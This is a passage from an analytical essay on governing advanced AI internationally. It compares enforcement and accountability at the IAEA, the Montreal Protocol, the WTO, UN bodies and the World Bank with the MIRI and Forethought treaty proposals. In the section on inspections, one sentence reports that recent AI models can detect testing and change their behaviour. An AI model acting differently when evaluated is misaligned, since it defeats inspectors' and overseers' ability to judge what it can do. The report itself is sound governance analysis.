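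A similar clause in Forethought's plan requires a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the United States needed Intelsat's other members, because a satellite network is of little use without ground stations in their countries. The partners in an AGI project would have less to bargain with once AGI existed, since the United States might no longer depend on Dutch machines or Korean chips. They would be safer if the first treaty already set the later voting shares and a date for them to take effect without another vote.

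## How rules could be enforced on states and companies

A voting rule decides which measures pass, but a state that loses the vote may still ignore the result. Enforcement involves four tasks, which are detecting possible breaches, judging whether they broke the rules, punishing violators, and stopping the punisher from abusing its power. A body can do one task well and another badly. Nuclear inspectors, for instance, have become fairly good at detecting breaches but cannot punish anyone.

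### When a breach does not pay

The economist Gary Becker analysed ordinary crime in 1968 by comparing what an offender gains with what he can expect to lose. For a state, a breach does not pay when:

chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × penalty > gain

Suppose a secret training run is worth 100 units to a state, and inspectors have a 50% chance of finding it. If the state is always punished when caught, the penalty must exceed 200 units to deter it. If a powerful protector blocks punishment four times in five, the penalty must exceed 1,000.

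| State | Chance of detection | Chance of punishment once detected | Penalty that outweighs a gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protector | 50% | 100% | More than 200 |
| Has a protector | 50% | 20% | More than 1,000 |
| Has a protector, perfect inspection | 100% | 20% | More than 500 |
| Can veto its own punishment | Any | 0% | None is enough |

A treaty with the same rules for everyone can still be enforced unequally. If the penalty for cheating is 300, a state without a protector expects to lose 150 by cheating and so complies, while a state with a protector expects to lose only 30 and so cheats. Better inspections do not solve the problem, because even with perfect detection the protected state would expect to lose only 60, which is too little to deter it.

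Members could raise the penalty above 1,000 to deter both states, but this would make false accusations very harmful. If inspectors had a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest state that had no protector, that state would expect to lose 50 or more just by being a member.

Governments don't really calculate like this. Many keep their promises out of habit or concern for their reputation, while one that fears for its survival may accept almost any penalty. The formula also leaves out delay, and a punishment that arrives after a state has built a bomb or a dangerous model comes too late to prevent that.

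### What nuclear inspectors may do

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members to let the IAEA check all their peaceful nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), are exempt and accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer.

Nuclear inspectors compare a country's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to watch material between visits. In 2025 they spent more than 14,000 days in the field, visited more than 1,400 sites and reached conclusions about 179 states, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026).

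If a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA's board of 35 governments can find it in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. No government has a veto on the board, so the board can rule against a great power's ally. But each of the Security Council's five permanent members can still veto any punishment by the Council.

### Iraq and North Korea

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared and found nothing seriously wrong, while Iraq was trying to make material for a bomb at sites it had not declared. After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere, and they uncovered and dismantled the programme.

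In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and look for traces of nuclear work. More than 140 states have accepted such a protocol. But states can refuse, and Iran, which had applied its protocol without ratifying it, stopped in 2021.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under it until 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in April the agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only called on it to cooperate.

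A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test, 13 years after the case was first referred to it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop the weapons programme. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored compliance with the sanctions.

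### Iran

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear work. Russia and China did not protect Iran that time. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its activities, then imposed sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The 2015 nuclear deal suspended the sanctions in return for limits on Iran's programme, but the United States left the deal in 2018.

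The IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. This chronology comes from an IAEA report of 13 November 2026, published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

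Before the bombing, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. The IAEA estimates that this would be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting*. Inspectors no longer know how much remains or where it is, though this does not prove that Iran has diverted any of it to weapons. The attacks damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they also led to the end of the inspections that had tracked the uranium.

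In June 2026 the IAEA's board demanded information and access from Iran by 21 votes to three, with ten abstentions, according to News' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding information on Irans uranium stocks* (2026). Iran still did not comply, so on 9 September the board reported it to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Council's 15 members supported it (Massoud (2026), in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). The sanctions had returned in 2025 under a procedure that a veto could not stop, but that procedure did not protect the monitoring from a veto. An AI treaty with automatic penalties would also need automatic inspections to support those penalties.

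The Council was able to discuss Iran on 27 October because vetoes don't apply to votes on its agenda. Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, again asked for access. At the time, inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* describes the referral as largely symbolic, since Russia and China can block any new sanctions.

Iran's representative accused the Council of a double standard for staying silent about the American and Israeli attacks. Iran's refusal to admit inspectors still breaks its obligations, but the complaint has some merit. Grossi has said that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear sites violate international law, and the United States can veto any penalty for them. The Council therefore could not punish the countries that bombed Iran, just as it could not punish Iran for shutting out inspectors.

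These cases make the IAEA's record look worse than it is, because nobody can count the governments that decided not to build a bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Inspections probably helped keep the number low, but so did American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany.

### The Montreal Protocol

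The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is one of the most successful treaties with binding limits. It has almost eliminated production of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every UN member has joined. According to a UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022, the ozone layer is expected to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

Members of the Montreal Protocol restrict trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so a country that stays out loses suppliers and customers. Developing countries received an extra ten years to meet the early limits. They also received help with the cost of complying from a fund that has spent several billion dollars on replacing the chemicals.

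Members that fall behind usually get help before punishment. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the deadline to stop making the chemicals. The other parties restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors helped pay to close the factories. Russia stopped production by the end of 2000.

The most serious known breach came to light in May 2018, when scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012. CFC-11 is a banned gas once common in insulating foam, and countries were reporting almost no production of it. Campaigners then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using it. In 2019 another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and global emissions soon fell sharply.

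China's official reports had not revealed the problem. Independent scientists found it because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. The treaty's members did not penalize China, so this case is better evidence that detection and publicity work than that punishment does. Compliance was also fairly cheap, since chemical companies could sell substitutes. A government that expected superintelligence to give it a decisive military advantage would give up much more by complying.

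### The World Trade Organization's missing judges

The WTO created an unusually strong court system in 1995. A panel hears a dispute first, and the loser can appeal to the Appellate Body, which should have seven judges. Their ruling becomes binding unless every member rejects it, including the country that won. If the loser doesn't comply, the winner can ask permission to restrict trade with it.

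The World Trade Organization's dispute system could enforce rulings even against the United States. After its judges ruled against American steel tariffs in November 2003, the EU prepared to put tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs the following month. Small states could also win cases, but they had less power to enforce the rulings. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case against the United States over online gambling. In 2007 it received the right to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, which was too little to change American policy.

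The United States has also halted appeals at the World Trade Organization by blocking new appointments to its Appellate Body, which require consensus. It did so because it thought the judges had exceeded their powers. Since December 2019 the body has had too few judges to hear a new appeal. A country that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it, as the United States did in 2023 over its 2018 steel tariffs. The EU, China and other members have set up a substitute appeals system, but it binds only the countries that join.

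An AI treaty could prevent a single state from shutting down its court by letting members elect judges by majority vote and keeping judges in office until their successors take office. A state could still ignore a ruling or leave the treaty, but the court could continue to hear cases against other members.

### What inspectors could check in AI

Many proposals for checking compliance with AI rules borrow from nuclear inspections. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on this history. Some compare advanced chips to the material for a bomb, because both are physical, hard to make and available from few suppliers. Critics reply that AI is mostly software, has many ordinary uses and is much harder to detect.

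In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues are most confident that inspectors could check large computing sites and least confident that they could check research.

| What inspectors would check | Likely difficulty | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing sites | Fairly easy | Electricity use, satellite images, visits |
| New AI chips | Fairly easy | Records from a small number of factories |
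| Chips already sold | Harder | Sales records, intelligence, required declarations |
| What existing models are doing | Harder | Inspectors or monitoring equipment on site |
| Small training runs | Very hard | Tips from staff |
| New algorithms | Very hard | Interviews, embedded auditors, whistleblowers |

The draft treaty requires states to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a monitored facility. It also bans some research, which raises more serious questions about freedom. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow what many of them do. The treaty's officials could monitor the jobs of people who used to do banned research, and American and Chinese officials would interview them. Tracking scientists' careers affects individuals rather than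 companies, so it comes closer than inspecting data centres to the surveillance that opponents of a world authority fear.

Military computing is another difficulty. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, and Scher and colleagues admit that other countries might think this unfair. Forethought's plan also requires checks that large models its members train on their own cannot automate much of AI research.

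Inspectors with full access to a model could still misjudge what it can do. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem when they weigh uranium.

MIRI's draft would also allow up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. A state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, except that the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites. But under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as a model, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. A powerful state would be more likely to be punished under that rule, because it could not block the search for evidence by itself. However, no country has ever requested a surprise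 inspection under the Convention, perhaps because governments fear a request against them in return.

### Penalties in the MIRI and Forethought plans

Under MIRI's draft, an accused state must respond to a complaint within five days. If the Executive Council finds a breach, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks, chip seizures, and military strikes on AI facilities. States should use them only as a last resort and may not use them to annex territory or change a government.

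A state with credible evidence can strike without the Council's permission, and the other parties promise not to retaliate if the strike meets the treaty's conditions. The Council reviews strikes afterwards. The United States or China could apparently veto a finding against itself, so a small country bombed by mistake might have no remedy.

A state that leaves the treaty must hand over or disable its large chip clusters during its year of notice, and other states may still use force if it later tries to build superintelligence. This removes the exit that North Korea used, but it also makes the right to withdraw much less valuable to a state that thinks the Council is treating it unfairly.

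Forethought's proposal relies mainly on trade for enforcement. A country that trains a very large model without permission, or attacks a member, can lose its "good standing", and with it the AI trade and profits described earlier. This approach resembles the Montreal Protocol's combination of trade limits and aid, and is much less dangerous than bombing. It would work best against countries that depend heavily on the members, while China would have less to lose because it has its own chips and models.

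The United States could use its blocking vote to shield an ally from punishment, because the vote applies to major decisions, including those about enforcement and a country's standing. Some scholars in Hatz's review warn that clubs of advanced countries that control supplies could deepen global inequality. Others have long made the same complaint about the nuclear system.

For the United States, Forethought instead proposes putting half of the project's computing in the other founding countries and requiring at least six of the nine founders to agree before anyone could decrypt the project's models. Like the shared shutdown switches, these controls would be in place before a dispute, so the other founders would not need to win a vote on sanctions after a breach.

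Shared control probably restrains a powerful state better than a threat to punish it later. But the plan doesn't specify whether one leader could use the switches alone. If so, any founder could threaten to shut down the project to get its way. If several had to agree, the switches would be harder to abuse but slower to use in an emergency. American forces could also seize the data centres in the United States, though these might already be switched off.

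### Companies and their home governments

A company cannot veto a penalty, but its home government may try to protect it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum is $1.2 billion. If that company had a 50% chance of being caught and fined, a breach worth more than $600 million would still be profitable on average. The threat of losing access to the EU market would probably deter a large developer more than the fine would.

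In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs on the EU. A world AI authority could face the same pressure whenever it punished an American or Chinese company. It could resist more easily if many governments imposed the penalty together, because the company's home government would have to threaten all of them.

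### A world police force or the member states

A world police force could act without waiting for governments. But to enforce a ruling against the United States or China, it would need to be stronger than either country's armed forces. As with Clark and Sohn's world police, no state could then resist it if it abused its power. A weaker force could close a data centre in Kenya but not one in Texas, so the strongest states would still escape enforcement, and the authority could use the force to oppress everyone else.

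The UN's founders wanted member states to keep troops available for the Security Council, but governments never made the necessary agreements. Instead, the Council authorises willing states to use force, as it did after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. This in practice exempts the great powers and their allies, because no coalition is likely to fight the United States or China over an unlawful AI training run.

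Some scholars propose relying on deterrence between rivals. Hatz describes a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power knows that others could sabotage its project if it tried to dominate the world with superintelligence. This could restrain even the United States and China without a world authority. But each government would judge for itself whether its rival had gone too far, and a mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

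Enforcement by member states is the less dangerous choice for an AI authority, even though it treats countries less equally. A biased penalty can badly harm a weak country, but the country keeps its government and can look for other partners. Members can also reduce the bias by putting something valuable under joint control before a dispute starts. After Poland's government defied a court order in 2021, the EU could collect the fines without police because the Commission could deduct them from money it owed the country. A world AI authority could similarly hold large deposits from its members, though the United States and China would be hard to persuade to pay deposits big enough to matter.

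Even without a police force, sanctions can become oppressive. The sanctions the UN Security Council imposed on Iraq in 1990 had no end date, so the United States or Britain could keep them in place by vetoing any proposal to lift them. Most lasted until 2003 and impoverished ordinary Iraqis, who had no say in what Saddam Hussein did. Penalties in an AI treaty could instead expire after a year unless the members renewed them. Renewal would have to require only a majority vote, with no vetoes, because otherwise a guilty state's ally could block it and let the penalties expire.

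## Corruption, abuse and redress inside international bodies

The UN's attempt to relieve the hardship that its sanctions caused in Iraq led to probably the worst corruption scandal in its history. Officials and firms can profit from an international body's powers. But such bodies have also done great harm without anyone taking a bribe, and the victims have often found it harder to get a hearing than officials accused of corruption.

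### The Oil-for-Food Programme

From December 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil again, provided that buyers paid into a UN-controlled account at the French bank BNP and that the money was spent on approved purposes, mainly food, medicine and other civilian goods. The Independent Inquiry Committee, led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the American central bank, later investigated the programme. According to its report, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of goods from 3,614 companies.

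Iraq could choose its own customers and suppliers, so Saddam Hussein's government could demand secret payments from them. Between autumn 2000 and autumn 2002, it charged oil buyers an extra 10 to 30 cents a barrel. Most buyers paid into accounts the government controlled in Jordan and Lebanon, and some took cash to Iraqi embassies. The surcharges raised about $229 million.

Kickbacks on goods raised much more, about $1.55 billion. Suppliers paid inflated fees for transport inside Iraq and, from mid-2000, usually another 10% for "after-sales service". A firm selling trucks worth $10 million could write a contract for $11 million, send $1 million to an Iraqi account, and collect the full $11 million from the UN account, so the bribe came out of money meant for ordinary Iraqis.

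Volcker's committee linked surcharges to the contracts of 139 companies and kickbacks to those of 2,253, including Siemens, Volvo Construction Equipment and the Australian wheat exporter AWB. It stressed that a company might not have known about a payment, because an agent might have made it.

Several checks on the UN's oil-for-food programme failed. BNP could often see which large traders were behind the little-known companies that bought the oil, but the traders were also its clients and wanted secrecy. An oil inspector took bribes to let a tanker load extra oil on two occasions before the ship's captain alerted the authorities. Benon Sevan, the UN official who ran the programme, faced American charges of taking about $160,000 on behalf of the Iraqi government, according to Reuters' *Former UN oil-for-food head charged with bribery* (2007). He denied wrongdoing and did not stand trial,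 because he was in his native Cyprus, which did not extradite its citizens.

Iraq earned about $11 billion by selling oil outside the programme, mostly to neighbouring countries. This was six times what it made from surcharges and kickbacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* notes that Security Council members, including the United States, knew about these sales and did not punish the countries involved. The US government exempted Turkey and Jordan from its own penalties every year. More honest UN officials would not have stopped this trade, because governments tolerated it.

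The kickbacks became a public scandal only after Saddam Hussein fell. In January 2004 the Iraqi newspaper Al Mada published a list of 270 people and organisations that had allegedly received rights to buy oil, and two months later the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, announced the inquiry. Volcker told member states that the UN's own auditors and inspectors had lacked the influence, independence and staff they needed, according to a United Nations press release.

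His committee could not compel witnesses to testify or punish anyone, so it depended on national prosecutors. A company's risk of punishment therefore depended heavily on where it was based. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that only about a quarter of the forty countries whose citizens or companies were implicated had asked for the committee's evidence. American courts sent the oil trader David Chalmers to prison for two years and the oil trader Oscar Wyatt for one, and Chevron paid $20 million, according to LawFuel's *Oil Companies And Chief Executive Sentenced For Saddam Hussein Oil Kickback Deals*. France fined the oil company Total €750,000, then the legal maximum, in 2016 (DW's *Total fined for graft in UN Iraq aid program* (2016)). Russian companies had bought almost a third of the oil, but Russia reportedly declined to investigate the committee's claims.

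### The UNOPS loans

The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS) manages construction and other projects for governments and UN agencies, which pay it fees. It built up a reserve from these fees and began investing some of it in housing and renewable energy. Its deputy head, Vitaly Vanshelboim, ran the scheme and brought in deals that placed $58.8 million with three companies linked to one businessman, David Kendrick. Devex's *What went wrong with UNOPS' ambitious impact investing initiative* reports that the main borrower was supposed to plan more than a million homes in six countries, although it had never delivered a project of that size.

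The UN concluded that Vanshelboim and his family had received at least $3.1 million in benefits from Kendrick. The benefits included an interest-free loan and a sponsorship deal for a son who played tennis, according to the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Vanshelboim v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024). Vanshelboim disputed some of the figures but admitted that he had not disclosed the arrangements. A committee had to review the deals, but he supervised most of its members and pressed them to decide quickly. Few of them knew how to assess such investments.

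Outside auditors gave UNOPS a clean opinion on its accounts for every year from 2012 to 2024 (UNOPS, *Report on the implementation of the recommendations*, 2025). A clean opinion means that the accounts give a fair picture of an organisation's finances, so an organisation can receive one even if its managers chose their business partners dishonestly. Auditors could likewise approve the accounts of an AI regulator whose inspectors were passing unsafe models.

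Devex journalists exposed the loans in April 2022, and the head of UNOPS, Grete Faremo, resigned soon after. The United States and other donors demanded that the UN recover the money and hold officials responsible, according to Devex's *Donors demand accountability in UNOPS scandal*. The UN dismissed Vanshelboim in January 2023.

He took his case to the Dispute Tribunal, a court for UN staff, mainly to challenge a fine and an order to repay the losses. In October 2024 three judges upheld the fine and put the loss he had caused at $58.8 million. He appealed, and a year later the case went to a full bench, according to the UN Appeals Tribunal's *Outcome of Judgments rendered by the United Nations Appeals Tribunal* (2025). UNOPS has set aside money until the end of 2027 to recover the funds and pursue criminal cases. Like the Volcker committee, it needs national authorities to prosecute anyone.

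### The resignation of the European Commission

The European Commission also had to answer for fraud and favouritism, but it answered to an elected parliament that could dismiss it. In December 1998 Paul van Buitenen, a Dutch auditor at the Commission, gave members of the European Parliament documents about irregularities that he thought his superiors were covering up. The Commission suspended him on half pay. In January 1999 a motion to dismiss the Commission failed, but the Parliament secured an inquiry by five independent experts.

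The experts reported on 15 March. They criticised the Commission's control over its programmes and said it was hard to find anyone with a sense of responsibility, but they did not find that any commissioner had personally profited from fraud. They also found that Édith Cresson, the research commissioner, had hired a dentist she knew well as a scientific adviser, and that he did little useful work. The whole Commission, led by Jacques Santer, resigned that night because it expected the Parliament to dismiss it.

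The Commission resigned about three months after van Buitenen's disclosure, a much faster response than any in the Oil-for-Food case. The Parliament could only remove all the commissioners together, so when Cresson refused to resign, honest commissioners lost their jobs too. In 2006 the European Court of Justice ruled that she had breached her duties, but let her keep her full pension. Van Buitenen received a reprimand and later left for the Netherlands.

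### UN rule in Kosovo

In all three scandals, people misused their office to benefit themselves or their friends. The UN's government of Kosovo raised a different problem, because officials could do harm with powers the Security Council had lawfully given them. That government is also the nearest thing to a world government ruling people directly.

After NATO's bombing campaign forced Serbian troops out of Kosovo in June 1999, the Security Council put the territory under a UN mission, UNMIK. The secretary-general appointed the mission's head, who held all legislative and executive power over about two million people and ran the courts. He could make a law by signing it, and could appoint or dismiss any judge. In 2000 and 2001, UNMIK used executive orders to keep several suspects in detention after judges had ordered their release.

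A regulation of August 2000 gave the UN mission in Kosovo and its staff immunity from Kosovo's courts. The UN has good reasons to seek immunity in countries it doesn't govern, since a hostile government could use its judges to obstruct aid workers or inspectors. But in Kosovo the UN was the government, so immunity left people without a court that could overrule it.

In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights declined to hear a case about two boys who had found unexploded NATO cluster bombs. One of the boys died, and their family blamed French peacekeepers for failing to clear the site. The judges said clearing mines was the responsibility of the UN, which has not joined the European human rights convention.

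UNMIK created a Human Rights Advisory Panel in 2006. The panel's three international jurists could investigate complaints and recommend compensation, but the head of the mission decided whether to follow their advice. Their best-known case concerned about 600 displaced people, mostly Roma, whom the UN had housed in camps on land contaminated with lead. Some families stayed for more than ten years, although UN officials had known about the danger since 2000.

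In 2016 the panel found that UNMIK had violated the rights of the 138 people who complained about the camps, and recommended an apology and compensation. The UN expressed regret the following year but did not pay the victims individually. It announced a voluntary fund for community projects, to which governments gave almost nothing.

UNMIK took over a territory with no working police or courts, and it might have struggled to restore order if judges could have suspended every decision. It also organised elections and gradually handed power to local institutions before Kosovo declared independence in 2008. But the emergency in 1999 was a poor reason for leaving families on poisoned land years later. An AI authority created after a disaster could similarly keep its emergency immunity unless the treaty set a date for that immunity to end.

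### Cholera in Haiti

In October 2010, sewage from a UN camp housing Nepalese peacekeepers got into a river in Haiti and started a cholera epidemic. More than 800,000 people fell ill and, according to official figures, nearly 10,000 died. Doctors had not recorded cholera in Haiti for at least a century.

The UN's agreement with Haiti promised a commission to hear claims against the peacekeepers, but the UN did not set one up, and had never done so in any peacekeeping mission. Lawyers for 5,000 victims asked for compensation in 2011. The UN refused in 2013, saying the claims would require a review of political and policy matters.

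The victims then sued in New York. A 1946 convention makes the UN immune from lawsuits unless it waives its immunity, but also requires it to provide another way to settle private claims against it. The victims argued that the UN could not claim immunity because it had not provided one. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2015, and an appeals court agreed in August 2016 that the UN's immunity did not depend on whether it had offered the victims another remedy.

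That December the secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, apologised that the UN had not done enough about the epidemic, but did not accept legal responsibility. He proposed a $400 million programme to fight cholera and help the victims, but over the next few years governments gave only about a twentieth of that.

Vanshelboim, by contrast, had a hearing before three judges, who reviewed a case file of more than 9,000 pages. The UN gives its employees a court because they cannot sue it anywhere else. The same reasoning would apply to other people the UN harms, but they have no comparable court.

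### Frozen assets and the Kadi judgments

Outsiders have sometimes forced even the Security Council to change its procedures. In 1999 the Council began ordering all states to freeze assets linked to the Taliban, and it later added al-Qaeda. A committee of the Council's 15 members kept the list of targets. A government could propose a name on secret evidence, and the committee did not hear the person before deciding. Because the committee worked by consensus, a single member could keep someone on the list indefinitely.

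The UN Security Council's sanctions committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's measure against him because he had not seen the evidence and could not defend himself. The judges said they were ruling only on EU law, not on the Security Council's resolution. But if European states could not lawfully freeze the assets of people on the list, the Security Council could not rely on them to carry out its orders.

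The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and kept the freeze in place. He won again in July 2013 because some of the reasons were too vague to answer and nobody had produced evidence for the others.

By then the Council had improved its procedure. In December 2009 it created an Ombudsperson, an independent official to whom people on the list could apply. At first the committee could ignore the Ombudsperson's findings, but since June 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the committee unanimously decides to keep it. A member can still refer the case to the Security Council, but keeping the name there needs nine votes and no veto, so one government alone can no longer keep a person on the list. Kadi came off the list in October 2012, after the Ombudsperson reviewed his case.

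By early 2019 the office had completed about 80 cases, and roughly seven applicants in ten had succeeded. More than 50 people and 28 organisations had come off the list. This success rate suggests that many of the listings were wrong or out of date, although people with weak cases may not have applied.

The Ombudsperson covers only the sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, so people under other UN sanctions do not have the same protection. The office cannot award compensation for years of frozen assets, and it sees secret evidence only if governments choose to share it. The post was also vacant for almost a year from August 2017.

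The European judges had influence over the Council because it needed national governments to freeze bank accounts. Haitian victims had no such advantage, since the UN did not need a court's help to refuse their claims. For the same reason, an AI regulator that relied on national courts to enforce its orders would have to take those courts seriously, while one that could switch off chips remotely could ignore them. But American or Chinese judges might protect their own country's developers from a fair order.

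### Complaints against the World Bank

The World Bank set up an Inspection Panel in 1993, after an independent review criticised its support for a huge dam in western India. Two or more people who think a Bank project has harmed them can complain to the panel without their government's permission. The panel's three members investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies and report to the Bank's board. They serve one five-year term and can never work for the Bank again, so the hope of a later job there can't influence them.

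The panel's first case concerned a planned dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995. But the panel cannot stop a project or award damages, so complainants depend on the board to act. It also checks only whether the Bank followed its own policies, so the Bank can comply and still do harm if those policies are bad.

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies, has a separate complaints office. In 2008 the IFC agreed to lend $450 million for a coal power plant in Gujarat, India. Local people said the plant had damaged their fishing and farming, and in 2013 the complaints office found that the IFC had not supervised the project properly. When the IFC's management took little action, Budha Ismail Jam and others sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters.

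When villagers sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), it claimed complete immunity. In *Jam v. IFC* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to one that international organisations have only the same immunity under American law as foreign governments, which people can sue over some commercial activities. The villagers still lost, because lower courts decided that their case was essentially about conduct in India and so the exception for commercial activity in the United States did not apply.

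The ruling would help even less against the UN, which has its own treaty immunity. It would also help less against a regulator, because refusing a licence is an exercise of public power and not a commercial activity like lending money.

### Seven means of accountability

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane identified seven ways to hold powerful bodies to account. Most do not require world elections, so they partly answer Dahl's doubts about democratic control.

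| Means | How it works | Case | For a world AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors discipline or dismiss staff | The UN dismissed Vanshelboim | Yes, but it does not restrain the head |
| Supervisory | Another institution oversees the body | The European Parliament and the Santer Commission | Yes, through a board of governments |
| Fiscal | Funders demand explanations or withhold money | Donors pressed UNOPS | Yes, but large funders could abuse it |
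| Legal | Courts enforce the rules | The Kadi judgments | Only if the treaty limits immunity |
| Market | Customers or investors go elsewhere | UNOPS could lose clients | Hardly at all |
| Peer | Similar bodies judge its work | National laboratories could repeat its tests | Probably, if they had access to the models |
| Reputational | Press and public criticism does damage | Al Mada and Devex | Yes, unless most of its work is secret |

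In the Oil-for-Food and UNOPS cases, governments and managers imposed no serious punishment until journalists had published stories about them. This pattern is worrying for AI because a regulator would have to keep some test results secret to avoid teaching people how to carry out cyberattacks or make weapons. It could at least publish how many licences it refused, to whom and on what general grounds.

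A board made up of governments, and the funders behind it, are also likely to care most about how governments are affected. They acted when UNOPS lost money, but gave very little to Haitians or to the families in Kosovo. Grant and Keohane distinguish between answering to those who gave a body its power and answering to the people that power affects. An AI regulator could fully satisfy its member states and still treat a small company or an unpopular minority badly.

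A world regulator with a monopoly would also need stronger courts to make up for the missing competition, because developers could not go elsewhere.

### A licence wrongly refused

Suppose a fictional World AI Licensing Office refuses a licence to a small developer in Uruguay because a technician has confused its model's test results with another model's. The developer loses $500,000 in sales each month. It knows something is wrong, but the office's letter gives no reasons.

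The developer can ask the office to reconsider, though the same officials may be reluctant to admit their mistake. The developer can also sue in Uruguay or in the country where the office is based, but if the office has immunity like the UN's, the judge will probably dismiss the case. The staff tribunal would not hear the developer's complaint, though it would hear the technician's if he lost his job over the error.

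Its next hope is the Uruguayan government, which could raise the matter on the office's board. Uruguay might have only one vote, and its ministers might prefer to save their influence for a trade dispute. Uruguay could not sue the office at the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties to cases there. The UN General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion, but is unlikely to do so over one licence.

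The law of the sea offers a better model. If the International Seabed Authority refuses a mining contract to a state-sponsored company that meets the application conditions, the company can take the authority to a special chamber of an international tribunal in Hamburg. Member states can bring cases too. The judges cannot replace the authority's judgement with their own, but they can decide whether it broke its rules. This would be enough for the Uruguayan developer, which only wants the office to read the right test results.

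The court would also need to be quick. If an appeal took a year, the developer would lose $6 million and perhaps go bankrupt before it won. If judges had to decide within 60 days, it would lose about $1 million. Keeping the refusal in force during the appeal and compensating firms that win would be safer than letting them release the model in the meantime, because a single dangerous model could do far more damage than a delay. If the office issued 200 licences a year and wrongly refused two applications, a charge of $10,000 per licence would cover the $2 million in compensation.

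Secret evidence would make an appeal harder. If the office had relied on an intelligence report instead of a muddled test, it might refuse to show the developer the report, leaving the developer in much the same position as Kadi. In some national security cases, Britain appoints special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearance who can see the evidence and challenge it on the person's behalf. Once they have seen the evidence, they usually can't discuss it with the person, so they may miss an innocent explanation that only the person knows. A special advocate would still be much better than nothing, and the treaty could require the office to give the developer at least the main points of the case against it.

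The applicant might be Uruguay itself, if its health ministry wanted to train a large medical model. If the application were refused, Uruguay would have a stronger position than a private firm, because it could raise the refusal at the board in its own name and rally other small states. But it would have more to fear from complaining if the powerful member that caused the refusal also supplied most of Uruguay's chips. A right to go straight to the court would help, because Uruguay could then have its case heard without first winning a vote.

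## What comparisons across many international bodies show

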